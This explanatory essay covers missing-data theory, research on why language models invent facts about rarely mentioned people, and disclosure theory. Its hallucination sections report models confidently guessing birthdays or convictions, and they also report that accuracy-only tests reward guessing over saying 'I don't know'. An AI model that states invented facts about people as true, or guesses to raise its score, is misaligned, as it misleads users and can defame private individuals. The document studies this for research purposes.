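The first bracket contains only the bankruptcy rate and the second only the chance of an answer. The agency can therefore drop the second bracket when estimating θ, and the best estimate is 60 out of 600, or 10%. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* proves that, for one broad class of models, MAR is both sufficient and necessary for this shortcut.

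The requirement of distinct parameters is easy to overlook. Suppose a court's clerks fall behind whenever there is a lot of fraud. Every case is equally likely to get lost in the backlog, so a missing record is not evidence about that defendant. But the size of the backlog is evidence about how much fraud there is, and an analyst who ignored it would lose that information.

Ignoring the mechanism is also different from dropping the people with blanks. Analysts often drop incomplete rows, but according to *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022), this is generally justified only under MCAR. If the old forms caused the blanks, dropping the incomplete rows gives a bankruptcy rate of 10%, because most of the remaining people are southerners. Applying each branch's rate to all its applicants gives 100 bankruptcies in the north and 25 in the south, or 12.5% overall.

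That correction was possible because the agency knew the branch of everybody who left a blank. If somebody never appears in the agency's files, it has no data to adjust with. If people are either fully on file or wholly absent, an absent person has no observed data to condition on, so under MAR the chance of being absent cannot depend on any fact about them. The chance of being present is one minus that number, so it can't depend on any fact either, and MAR becomes MCAR, the strongest and least realistic of the assumptions. A private individual who appears in no source is in this position, whereas a celebrity whose birthday is missing usually has many other known facts that could explain the gap.

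### One set of answers, many explanations

The agency can't tell from its 600 answers which mechanism produced the blanks. If it assumes nothing about the 400 people whose answers are missing, it can only put bounds on the bankruptcy rate. If none of the 400 has gone bankrupt, the total is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all of them have, the total is 460, or 46%. The economist Charles Manski developed the use of such worst-case bounds. The gap between them is 40 percentage points because 40% of the answers are missing, and asking a million people would not narrow it if the same share were missing.

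Between these limits, the agency can run a sensitivity analysis, which means calculating the overall rate under different assumptions about how the silent differ from those who answered. The odds of bankruptcy among people who answered are 60 to 540, or 1 to 9. If the odds among the silent are three times as high, 1 to 3, then 100 of the 400 have gone bankrupt and the overall rate is 16%. If they are a third as high, 1 to 27, then about 14 have gone bankrupt and the overall rate is 7.4%.

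| Bankrupt among the 400 | Bankrupt among all 1,000 | Chance of an answer on file, if bankrupt | Chance of an answer on file, if never bankrupt | Likelihood ratio of a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 100% | 57% | 0 |
| 3.6% (one third of the odds) | 7.4% | 81% | 58% | 0.46 |
| 10% (MAR) | 10% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| 25% (three times the odds) | 16% | 38% | 64% | 1.75 |
| All | 46% | 13% | 100% | Infinite |

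Every row fits the agency's file exactly, with 60 people answering "yes", 540 answering "no" and 400 leaving a blank. But a blank is proof of "no" in the top row, no evidence in the middle row and proof of "yes" in the bottom row.

In 2008 Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved that for every MAR model there is an MNAR model that gives the observed data exactly the same probability, as *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) reports. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that checking a model of the missing values would require the missing values themselves. An analyst can therefore never fully rule out MNAR. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) recommends sensitivity analysis because models that fit equally well can have very different implications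 for the missing values.

Data could contradict some narrower assumptions. If a survey has two yes/no questions and people may skip either, each person falls into one of nine groups, and it takes eight numbers to describe the shares. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) studies models of such surveys, both MAR and MNAR, that have only seven free numbers, so some results would count against them. Such results can rule out a particular explanation for the blanks, but no result can confirm one, because a model that passes still has a rival that fits equally well.

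The agency has to learn the mechanism from outside the data. It could find out which branches used the old form. Better, it could pick 40 of the 400 silent people at random and check their names in a complete bankruptcy register. If 10 of them had gone bankrupt, that would support the row with 25%. Phoning the 40 would be less reliable, because the people most reluctant to answer on the form might also refuse to talk by phone.

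### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

If the agency suspects MNAR, it can build its suspicion into a model. A selection model first describes the true values and then how the chance of an answer depends on them:

P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | X) × P(R | Y, X)

The best-known example is James Heckman's, from 1979. It suits a quantity such as salary better than a yes/no answer. Suppose that the form also asks for each bookkeeper's last salary, and the agency fears that well-paid people are less willing to give it. The method goes as follows:

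1. Write an equation that predicts salary from known facts such as experience, plus an unexplained part.
2. Write a second equation for willingness to answer, with its own unexplained part. A person answers if their willingness is above zero.
3. Assume that the two unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Their correlation, ρ, is negative if people with surprisingly high salaries are less willing to answer.
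4. Fit the second equation to all 1,000 people. This is possible because the agency knows who answered, even where it doesn't know the salary.
5. For each person who answered, calculate a number called the inverse Mills ratio, which is the average unexplained willingness of people like them who answered. It is about 0.11 for somebody who had a 95% chance of answering and 1.40 for somebody who had only a 20% chance.
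6. Fit the salary equation to the people who answered, with this ratio as an extra variable. Its coefficient estimates how strongly selection distorts the salaries on file.
7. Remove that distortion and predict salaries for everybody.

Step 6 works best if something affects whether people answer but doesn't affect their salary. Economists call this variable an instrument, and they call the assumption that it has no direct effect on salary an exclusion restriction. The agency could create an instrument by sending reminders to a random half of the applicants. The warning about compensation in South Africa's truth commission worked in a similar way, since it changed who gave statements but could not change the violence that had already happened.

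Without an instrument, the correction relies on assuming a normal distribution. The inverse Mills ratio is then a curved function of the same facts that already predict salary, and only its curvature distinguishes it from them. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) proves that this can be enough if the values are normal and the chance of an answer either only rises or only falls as the value increases. But *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable* points out that nobody can check such a restriction from the data.

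There is good reason to doubt that Heckman's model fits salaries. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that people at the bottom and top of the earnings distribution are the least likely to report their earnings. Heckman's model cannot produce that pattern, because in it willingness to answer can only rise or only fall with earnings, other things being equal. An agency that used the model would get a precise but possibly misleading answer.

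A pattern-mixture model splits the same joint probability the other way. It describes people who answered and people who did not as separate groups:

P(Y, R | X) = P(R | X) × P(Y | R, X)

For bankruptcy this is 60% × 10% + 40% × q, where q is the rate among the silent. The agency has no data on q, so it must choose a value. If it chooses 10%, it gets the MAR answer of 10%, and if it chooses 25%, it gets 16%. I find nothing hidden in this formula, and that is its main attraction. A manager with no statistical training can give an opinion on how many silent applicants have gone bankrupt, but would struggle to estimate the correlation between two unexplained parts.

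### Measurements made by language models

A different kind of extra variable is informative about the missing answer itself. Suppose that all 1,000 bookkeepers, including the 400 silent ones, sent a covering letter, and a language model flags letters that hint at money trouble. Among people who answered the question, it flags 48 of the 60 who had gone bankrupt (80%) and 54 of the 540 who had not (10%). It also flags 96 of the 400 silent people. If the same two rates apply to them, and t of them have gone bankrupt, then:

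0.8t + 0.1(400 − t) = 96

The solution is t = 80, which makes the overall rate 14%. The flag is often wrong about individuals, but that doesn't distort the overall rate here, because the agency has measured how often it is wrong.

Statisticians call the flag a shadow variable. It has its own exclusion restriction, which requires that among people with the same true answer and the same known facts, the flag is unrelated to whether the answer is on file. This could easily fail, because bankrupt people who skip the question may also write more guarded letters. If the model flags only half of them, the equation gives t = 140 and an overall rate of 20%. The agency can't check whether this has happened, since it doesn't know which of the silent people have gone bankrupt.

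Classical methods also require a shadow variable to distinguish between all the possible answers well enough to give a single estimate. A yes/no flag can do that for a yes/no question, but generally not for a rating from 1 to 5. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong drop this requirement and call the variable a weak shadow variable. Their method finds the lowest and highest averages allowed by any mechanism compatible with both the recorded answers and the flags. A flag that is pure noise would satisfy the exclusion restriction but would not narrow the worst-case bounds.

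They tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Every conversation had a rating, so they had to simulate missing ratings. They gave language models personality descriptions of real people and asked how likely each person would be to leave a rating. They also prompted language models to assess the conversations, for instance by judging whether the customer's problem had been solved.

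Without these assessments, the bounds on the average rating were 2.05 points apart, which on a five-point scale corresponds to about half of the ratings being missing. With them, the bounds were 0.23 points apart on average, a reduction of 89%, and the midpoint was off by an average of 0.06 points. The assessments did not need to be very accurate to achieve this, since their average correlation with the true ratings was between 0.29 and 0.39.

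Prompts that asked a model to imitate the particular customer tended to predict ratings better, but they also picked up traits that affected whether the customer would leave a rating. Impersonal prompts about whether the problem was solved came closer to satisfying the exclusion restriction. Among conversations with the same true rating, the simulated chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between different assessments. The researchers could measure this only because they knew the ratings they had hidden. For ratings that are actually missing, they offer a sensitivity analysis, in which the bounds widen as the user allows larger violations of the restriction.

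The result is impressive, but it depends on having a transcript for every silent customer. Nobody has a comparable record for a person who appears in no source. Where some text about a private individual exists, the exclusion restriction looks doubtful, because whatever led a journalist to write about Miller would also have made a report of her conviction more likely.

### From forms to text about people

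Researchers have occasionally applied these categories to text. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, compared languages using translations of the Bible and of European Parliament debates, some of which were missing sentences. They warn that these gaps are rarely MCAR, because translators may skip sentences that are difficult or seem useless. A gap is MAR if the original sentence explains it, and MNAR if somebody made a translation and then deleted it because of what it said. But a collection of translations still resembles a table, with a row for each sentence and a column for each language, so the researchers could see every blank.

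A web search about Miller produces no such table, and no page has a blank field for her fraud convictions. Newspapers, like most sources, report that people were convicted but not that they weren't. Anyone who applied MAR to a newspaper archive would therefore find that everyone with a recorded answer had been convicted, and would infer that everyone else had been too. The theory rules this out by requiring that every possible value have some chance of being recorded, a condition Mathur and colleagues state at the start of their proof.

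Leaving aside false matches, silence in a source that lists only convictions always points towards "no", strongly or weakly, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR) unless the source's coverage is zero. On the agency's form, where both answers are possible, a blank can point either way. A chatbot would therefore have to know which kind of source it had searched to tell which way the silence points.

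The number of silent people is usually unknown as well. The agency knew it had sent out 1,000 forms. If it had only the 600 answers, and the true number of bookkeepers was 6,000, the worst-case bounds would run from 1% to 91%. A language model's training corpus also lacks this total. It contains the people somebody wrote about but no count of the people nobody wrote about, so any impression of how common convictions are among bookkeepers would come from an unrepresentative group.

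Several mechanisms also operate at once. Suppose a scanner loses 30% of all forms, and 20% of people who have gone bankrupt skip the question. The chance of a blank is 30% for people who have never gone bankrupt and 44% for those who have, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5. Most of the blanks are accidents even among the bankrupt, but the mixture is still MNAR. Text about people may be missing because of causes such as sealing, delisting, a crawler's settings or lack of interest, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

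A second silence also adds no evidence if one source copied the other. Suppose two background-check websites have no entry for Miller, and each silence alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the sites collect their records independently, the combined ratio is 0.25. If one copies the other, it stays at 0.5, even with ten more copies. Standard methods usually assume that each row of the table is an independent draw. Seaman and colleagues note that the simpler person-by-person definition of MAR does not apply when one person's gap depends on another's. Such dependence is normal on the web because one decision by a site's owner can hide articles about many people from every search engine.

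Even a perfect estimate for the population would not tell the agency whether Miller went bankrupt. If it learned that exactly 16% of the 1,000 people had gone bankrupt, it would know that 100 of the 400 silent people had, but not which ones. If it assumes nothing about the missing-data mechanism, the bounds are 6% and 46% for the population, and 0% and 100% for one silent person.

In *Updating with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon (2014) start from this kind of ignorance. They build on Glenn Shafer's 1985 argument that nobody can update correctly on an incomplete observation without knowing the protocol that produced it. They also cite Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, who argue that the generalised form of MAR seldom holds. De Cooman and Zaffalon instead apply Bayes' rule under every possible mechanism and report the lowest and highest resulting probabilities.

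They illustrate it with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens a different door that hides a goat, and the contestant can then stay or switch to the remaining door. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 2. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, and the contestant doesn't know the probability q that the host would choose door 2. The chance that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q), which lies between 0 and 1/2. The contestant can't give an exact probability but can still decide, because switching is never worse than staying.

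A range from 0% to 100% is too wide to decide whether Miller went bankrupt. De Cooman and Zaffalon would have a program return both "yes" and "no" as possible answers, so a chatbot would say that it cannot tell. Learning more about why the data are missing can shrink that set of answers but never contradict it. For example, if the agency discovers that the old forms explain all the blanks in Miller's branch, the range narrows to that branch's rate.

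However, the firm's owner may not need to know whether Miller went bankrupt. Suppose that 4% of bookkeepers who have gone bankrupt later steal from an employer, compared with 1% of those who have not, and that the blank is related to stealing only through bankruptcy. The chance that Miller will steal is between 1% and 4%. If the owner would hire somebody with a 4% risk, the missing answer does not affect the decision.

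## Why models invent facts about rarely mentioned people: results from learning theory

A missing answer leaves a blank on the agency's form, but a language model asked for Nora Miller's date of birth will produce a date unless it abstains. Learning theorists have estimated how often this should happen, starting from an old method for working out how much a sample has missed.

### Facts that turn up once

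Suppose somebody reads 20 birthday notices picked at random from a huge archive. Eight give Albert Einstein's birthday, five Marie Curie's and three Nelson Mandela's. The other four are about four different people. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next notice will be about somebody new as the share of notices whose subject has appeared exactly once. Here that is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Alan Turing devised the method and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

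To see why it works, we can set one notice aside and check whether its subject appears in any of the other 19. If not, the subject is new. Repeating this for each notice gives 20 trials, and the subject is new in four of them.

The quantity being estimated is the missing mass, the total probability of everything the source could have produced but the sample does not contain. The estimate does not show how many people are missing or who they are. Twenty notices are also far too few for a reliable figure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite a guarantee that an estimate from a million independent draws has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value.

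### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala apply this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it, but it cannot learn what the woman ate that way.

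The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, equally often in the kind of text it learned from. Models tend to become calibrated during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word.

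With at least 99% probability, their simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. If 20% of the facts in the corpus appear once, about 20% of new text from the same source would contain facts the corpus lacks.
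2. A calibrated model matches the source, so about 20% of its output has to be statements it has not seen.
3. Nearly all the plausible statements it has not seen are false, and nothing in the corpus shows which ones are true.
4. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

The proof assumes that documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all these facts are true. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Error-free training data should make the model's task easier, so real corpora could well give worse results. But Kalai and Vempala concede that having several facts in one document might reduce hallucination. The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true is doubtful for people, because a first name, for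 example, gives some clue to a person's age.

The bound cannot be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that hallucinates at no more than about the predicted rate. The model memorises its corpus and guesses at random just often enough to match the missing mass. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns found in simulations that hallucination varied with the novelty of the training set as the theorem predicts.

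The theorem leaves some well-known hallucinations unexplained. Models often invent references to articles, although most real articles appear in many places, including their authors' CVs. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. The theorem also does not explain why a model would add a celebrity's job to a short text about a namesake, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Wang and Song's test. The model had the text and could have checked its answer against it.

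### Birthdays and "I don't know"

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

The 2024 theorem did not cover questions or the option of declining to answer. To include them, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from an error-free corpus and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can be made to take it, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that:

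error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up only half of the test. A model that wrongly accepts a falsehood must produce it fairly often. When the model wrongly rejects a true statement, it gives too little probability to something that appears in real text. If it is calibrated, it has to give the missing probability to other statements, most of which are false.

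If a birthday never appears in the corpus, the model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one, so it can do no better in the test than to be wrong half the time. Doubling that 50% error rate gives 100%, so, apart from the small corrections, any date the model gives is almost certain to be wrong. A direct calculation gives nearly the same result, since a random guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365.

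Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus does not stop a calibrated model from inventing facts. Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 exchanges about birthdays, of which 400 answer "I don't know" and 600 give a date. If 200 of those dates belong to people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate, which counts facts answered exactly once as a share of all exchanges, is 20%. A calibrated model trained on this corpus would decline about 40% of the time but still invent a date about 20% of the time, so about a third of the dates it gave would be wrong. It would have learned how often people answer such questions, but not to answer only when it has the date.

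The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19% in a perfectly calibrated model. The 2024 bound would be useless here because its term for the ratio of true to false statements would subtract 300/364, or 82 percentage points.

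That 19% is an average that assumes users ask each question as often as it appears in the corpus. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong, while another person's might appear only in an obituary. Users who mostly ask about job applicants would see a much higher error rate than users who ask about physicists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume training examples and users' questions come from the same distribution, and they expect more errors when the distributions differ.

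The theory is less informative about the owner's question, whether Miller has ever been convicted of fraud. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the second term becomes 2/1, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option. With two choices, the error rate is at least that of the best available classifier. If 1% of applicants have a conviction and nothing else distinguishes them, a model that always answered "no" would be wrong 1% of the time, and the theorem does not rule out a rate that low.

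There are still two reasons to worry about a false "yes". First, newspapers seldom report that somebody has no conviction, so a calibrated model that closely matched their reporting could answer "yes" about far more than 1% of bookkeepers. Second, the question may assume that the person was convicted. "What sentence did Nora Miller receive for fraud?" has a false premise if she was never convicted. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar case, a prompt that begins to list the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no true continuation.

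### Tests that reward guessing

These results don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated to ordinary text. After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to make them more truthful. This tends to reduce both hallucination and calibration, but models still guess, for reasons that remain to be explained.

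*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models invent facts because developers choose between them using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score and might raise it. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

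The alternative is to subtract points for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

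| Threshold t | Cost of an error | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always, if there is any chance of being right |
| 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% confidence |
| 0.75 | 3 | Above 75% confidence |
| 0.9 | 9 | Above 90% confidence |

A penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer is enough to remove the reward for guessing a random birthday. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline to answer when a mistake would be serious.

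*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, provides some evidence for the role of incentives. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

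This shows that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. The experiment did not retrain any model under different scoring rules, so it does not show how much of the hallucination in current products these scores cause. The argument that developers optimise for leaderboard tests is still plausible, and most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which develops such models.

The scoring rule works well for Miller's birthday but badly for her conviction. In the earlier example, the empty web search added almost nothing to the model's confidence in "no". The model could still be 99.03% confident, so answering would raise its expected score even with a 99-point penalty for errors. To discourage an unsupported "no", a test would also have to score the model's description of its evidence. The model would get credit for stating that it found no record and that its sources would probably have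 missed one.

The rule also penalizes every error equally, although wrongly calling Miller a fraudster harms different people than wrongly clearing her does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a simplification and that the right penalty depends on the context.

### A model that produces nothing new

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, the training data are entirely true, so every hallucination is an innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that, conversely, a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate.

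Their proof keeps the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen statements. With probability at least 1 − d, where d is a small chance of failure that the reader chooses:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(dU))

Suppose at most a million statements are true and a trillion are unseen. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the new statements a model produces are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Nearly all the unseen statements are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones, whether it concentrates on a few or spreads its guesses over many.

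The paper also closes a gap in Kalai and Vempala's earlier work. The version of their bound with weaker assumptions became useless as the corpus grew. In the example just given, it would guarantee nothing beyond about a million documents. That left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination, which Kalai and Vempala ruled out only by adding an assumption that unseen statements are also equally likely to appear in future text. Das and Srivastava rule it out without that assumption, as long as the model continues to innovate.

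The tradeoff is a much weaker guarantee when they start from missing mass instead of the innovation rate. For a calibrated model and a missing mass of 20%, the example guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about one in five million. The result helps show what causes hallucination in this framework, but a developer could not use it to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

Das and Srivastava also tested very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. They repeated an experiment by Miao and Kearns with 10,000 made-up people, each with a name, date and place of birth, degree, university, job and employer. Every new combination the models produced was false, so the two rates were identical. This is unsurprising, since the details had no pattern to learn. In a second experiment, with 2,350 customer reviews, the two rates again rose and fell together,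 but here "hallucination" meant any text that a judge did not recognise as a possible review. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

Their account helps explain why search is only a partial remedy. They suggest treating a model and its search tool as one system, whose known statements include the training data and everything the tool can retrieve. Search reduces hallucination if it finds Miller's birthday, but if it finds nothing, any date in the answer is still an innovation.

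### When somebody removed the fact

These results all treat the training data as random draws, so a fact is missing because the draws happened not to include it. The theory gives the overall rate of such misses but does not explain why a particular person's fact is missing.

The birthday notices show how much filtering can change the estimate. In a random sample of 20 notices, four were about people who appear only once, which gave an estimate of 20%. Suppose a privacy filter deletes those four notices because people who appear only once are probably private individuals. The remaining 16 notices are about Einstein, Curie and Mandela, and the estimate falls to 0%. Suppose instead that the developer deletes repeated notices, as developers often do with duplicate documents. Seven notices remain, each about a different person, and the estimate rises to 100%.

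Neither figure shows what the original archive contained. The 0% is particularly misleading, because the model now has less information about private individuals than before. The theorem would no longer imply that it must invent birthdays when it writes freely, but users can still ask about the four people whose notices are gone. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike the training data as a separate cause of error, and the singleton rate does not measure that cause.

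Deliberately removing information also makes it less clear what counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava note that the 2024 framework does not define truth separately from the source. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that Wikipedia does not contain. If Miller had a conviction and every page about it were removed from the source, a true statement that she was convicted would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this problem because the correct answer remains correct even if it never appears in the corpus.

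But the 2025 version makes its own hidden assumption, that birthdays are missing at random (MAR). Whether the corpus contains Miller's birthday can depend on how well known she is but not on the date itself, because the setup fixes the probability that the corpus will answer a question before drawing the answer at random. The proof relies on this in the step called "the key trick", which treats the unseen answers as if they were chosen only after training has finished. If somebody removed facts because of their content, the missing answers are no longer an ordinary random selection, and that step fails.

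Suppose that 1,000 people stood trial for fraud and half were convicted. A newspaper reported each verdict once, and half of the reports later disappeared. A model learns from the remaining reports. When asked about someone whose report is missing, it guesses "convicted" at the same rate as convictions appear in the reports it learned from.

| What disappeared | Reports left: convicted / acquitted | Reports missing: convicted / acquitted | Wrong guesses about the missing verdicts |
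|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% |
| 80% of acquittals, 20% of convictions | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 68% |
| 80% of convictions, 20% of acquittals | 100 / 400 | 400 / 100 | 68% |

The Good-Turing estimate is the same in every row because 500 reports remain and each appears once, but selective removal makes the model's guesses less accurate than a coin toss. In the second row, people who were acquitted have asked for the old stories to be removed to protect their reputations. The model guesses "convicted" about most of them, so they are the people it is most likely to defame.

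A model that had the removal rates could do much better by treating a missing report as evidence. In the second row, it could infer that someone who stood trial and whose report is missing has an 80% chance of having been acquitted. In the third row, it could infer an 80% chance of a conviction, which is the information the removal was meant to hide.

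## What people infer when information is withheld: disclosure theory and field studies

That example fixed the removal rates in advance. In practice, people decide whether to keep quiet partly by guessing what others will infer from their silence, and what others infer depends on who keeps quiet. In 1981, two economists worked out how this mutual dependence can settle.

### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may leave the label blank, but may not lie. Grossman argues that a sensible buyer will assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly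 six.

The same thing can happen to job applicants. Suppose five bookkeepers scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an exam. Each can show the owner a certificate of their score for free, and nobody can forge one. The owner pays in proportion to the score, and assumes that anyone who doesn't show a certificate has the average score of those who don't.

| Who is still silent | Score the owner assumes | Who would now gain by showing the certificate |
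|---|---|---|
| All five | 70 | 80 and 90 |
| 50, 60 and 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 50 and 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. The applicant who scored 60 would prefer that everyone stay silent, because the owner would then assume a 70, but shows the certificate to avoid being taken for a 50. The rounds only illustrate the logic. In the theory, everyone works through it beforehand, and all but the lowest scorer disclose at once.

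Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and may leave out any of them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never withholds facts if that would leave the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth. A buyer who understands how the salesman behaves is right on average, and since his opinion is never too low, it can never be too high either. The buyer therefore learns everything that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

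The conclusion is weaker if the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact reported. On a one-page CV, for instance, a missing exam result might only mean that the applicant had better things to list.

Grossman asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose when it already forbids lying. In his example it doesn't, because buyers' suspicion is enough to make sellers disclose. But this depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom likewise assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, and suggests that later work could treat the number of facts the salesman has as uncertain.

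### Applicants with nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one looks the same to them as a manager who has none.

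The result changes if there are five more applicants who never took the exam but are just as able as the first five, so they would have scored 70 on average. The applicants with 70, 80 and 90 still show their certificates. That leaves seven silent applicants, whose average is (50 + 60 + 5 × 70) / 7, or about 65.7. The applicant with 60 now does better by staying silent, so unravelling stops.

A cost of disclosure has a similar effect, as the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose all the applicants took the exam, but showing a certificate costs as much as 8 points would earn. The applicant with 60 would be left with the equivalent of 52 after showing it, which is less than the 55 the owner assumes for the two silent applicants, so that applicant stays silent.

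| Situation | Who stays silent | Score the owner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a certificate and showing it is free | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone has a certificate but showing it costs 8 points | 50 and 60 | 55 |
| Showing it is free, but half the applicants never took the exam | 50, 60 and the five without a score | 65.7 |

In the last row, the owner pays the seven silent applicants correctly on average but wrongly as individuals. The five who never took the exam each lose about 4 points, and the two who are hiding low scores gain the same total. If 95 out of every 100 applicants had never taken the exam, the owner would assume a score of about 69.7 for each silent applicant, and those who were untested would lose almost nothing.

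Nora Miller is usually in the position of the untested applicants. She may have no document showing that she has never been convicted of fraud, and getting one could mean paying for searches in many courts. She may not know that the owner wants one. By contrast, when a large company leaves its annual profit out of a report, investors know that it has the figure and could easily publish it.

### Are people suspicious enough?

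*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for closer guesses, and senders earn more when the receiver guesses higher. If unravelling were complete, receivers would take silence to mean a 1.

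Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders took advantage of this. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. For example, if senders hide every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who ignores this selection guesses 3. A receiver who guesses 2 has recognised that hidden numbers tend to be low but still guesses too high on average, and a sender with a 1 profits from hiding it.

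Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers got no repeated feedback. The owner of a small firm also gets little feedback, because rejected applicants seldom reveal what they left out. People may therefore misjudge silence in hiring for longer than in a game where they learn the answer after every round.

Strong suspicion was correct in the game because every sender had a number and could show it for free. This does not mean that people should generally be more suspicious. If most applicants in a pool had never been tested, an equally suspicious owner would treat people with no score as if they had failed.

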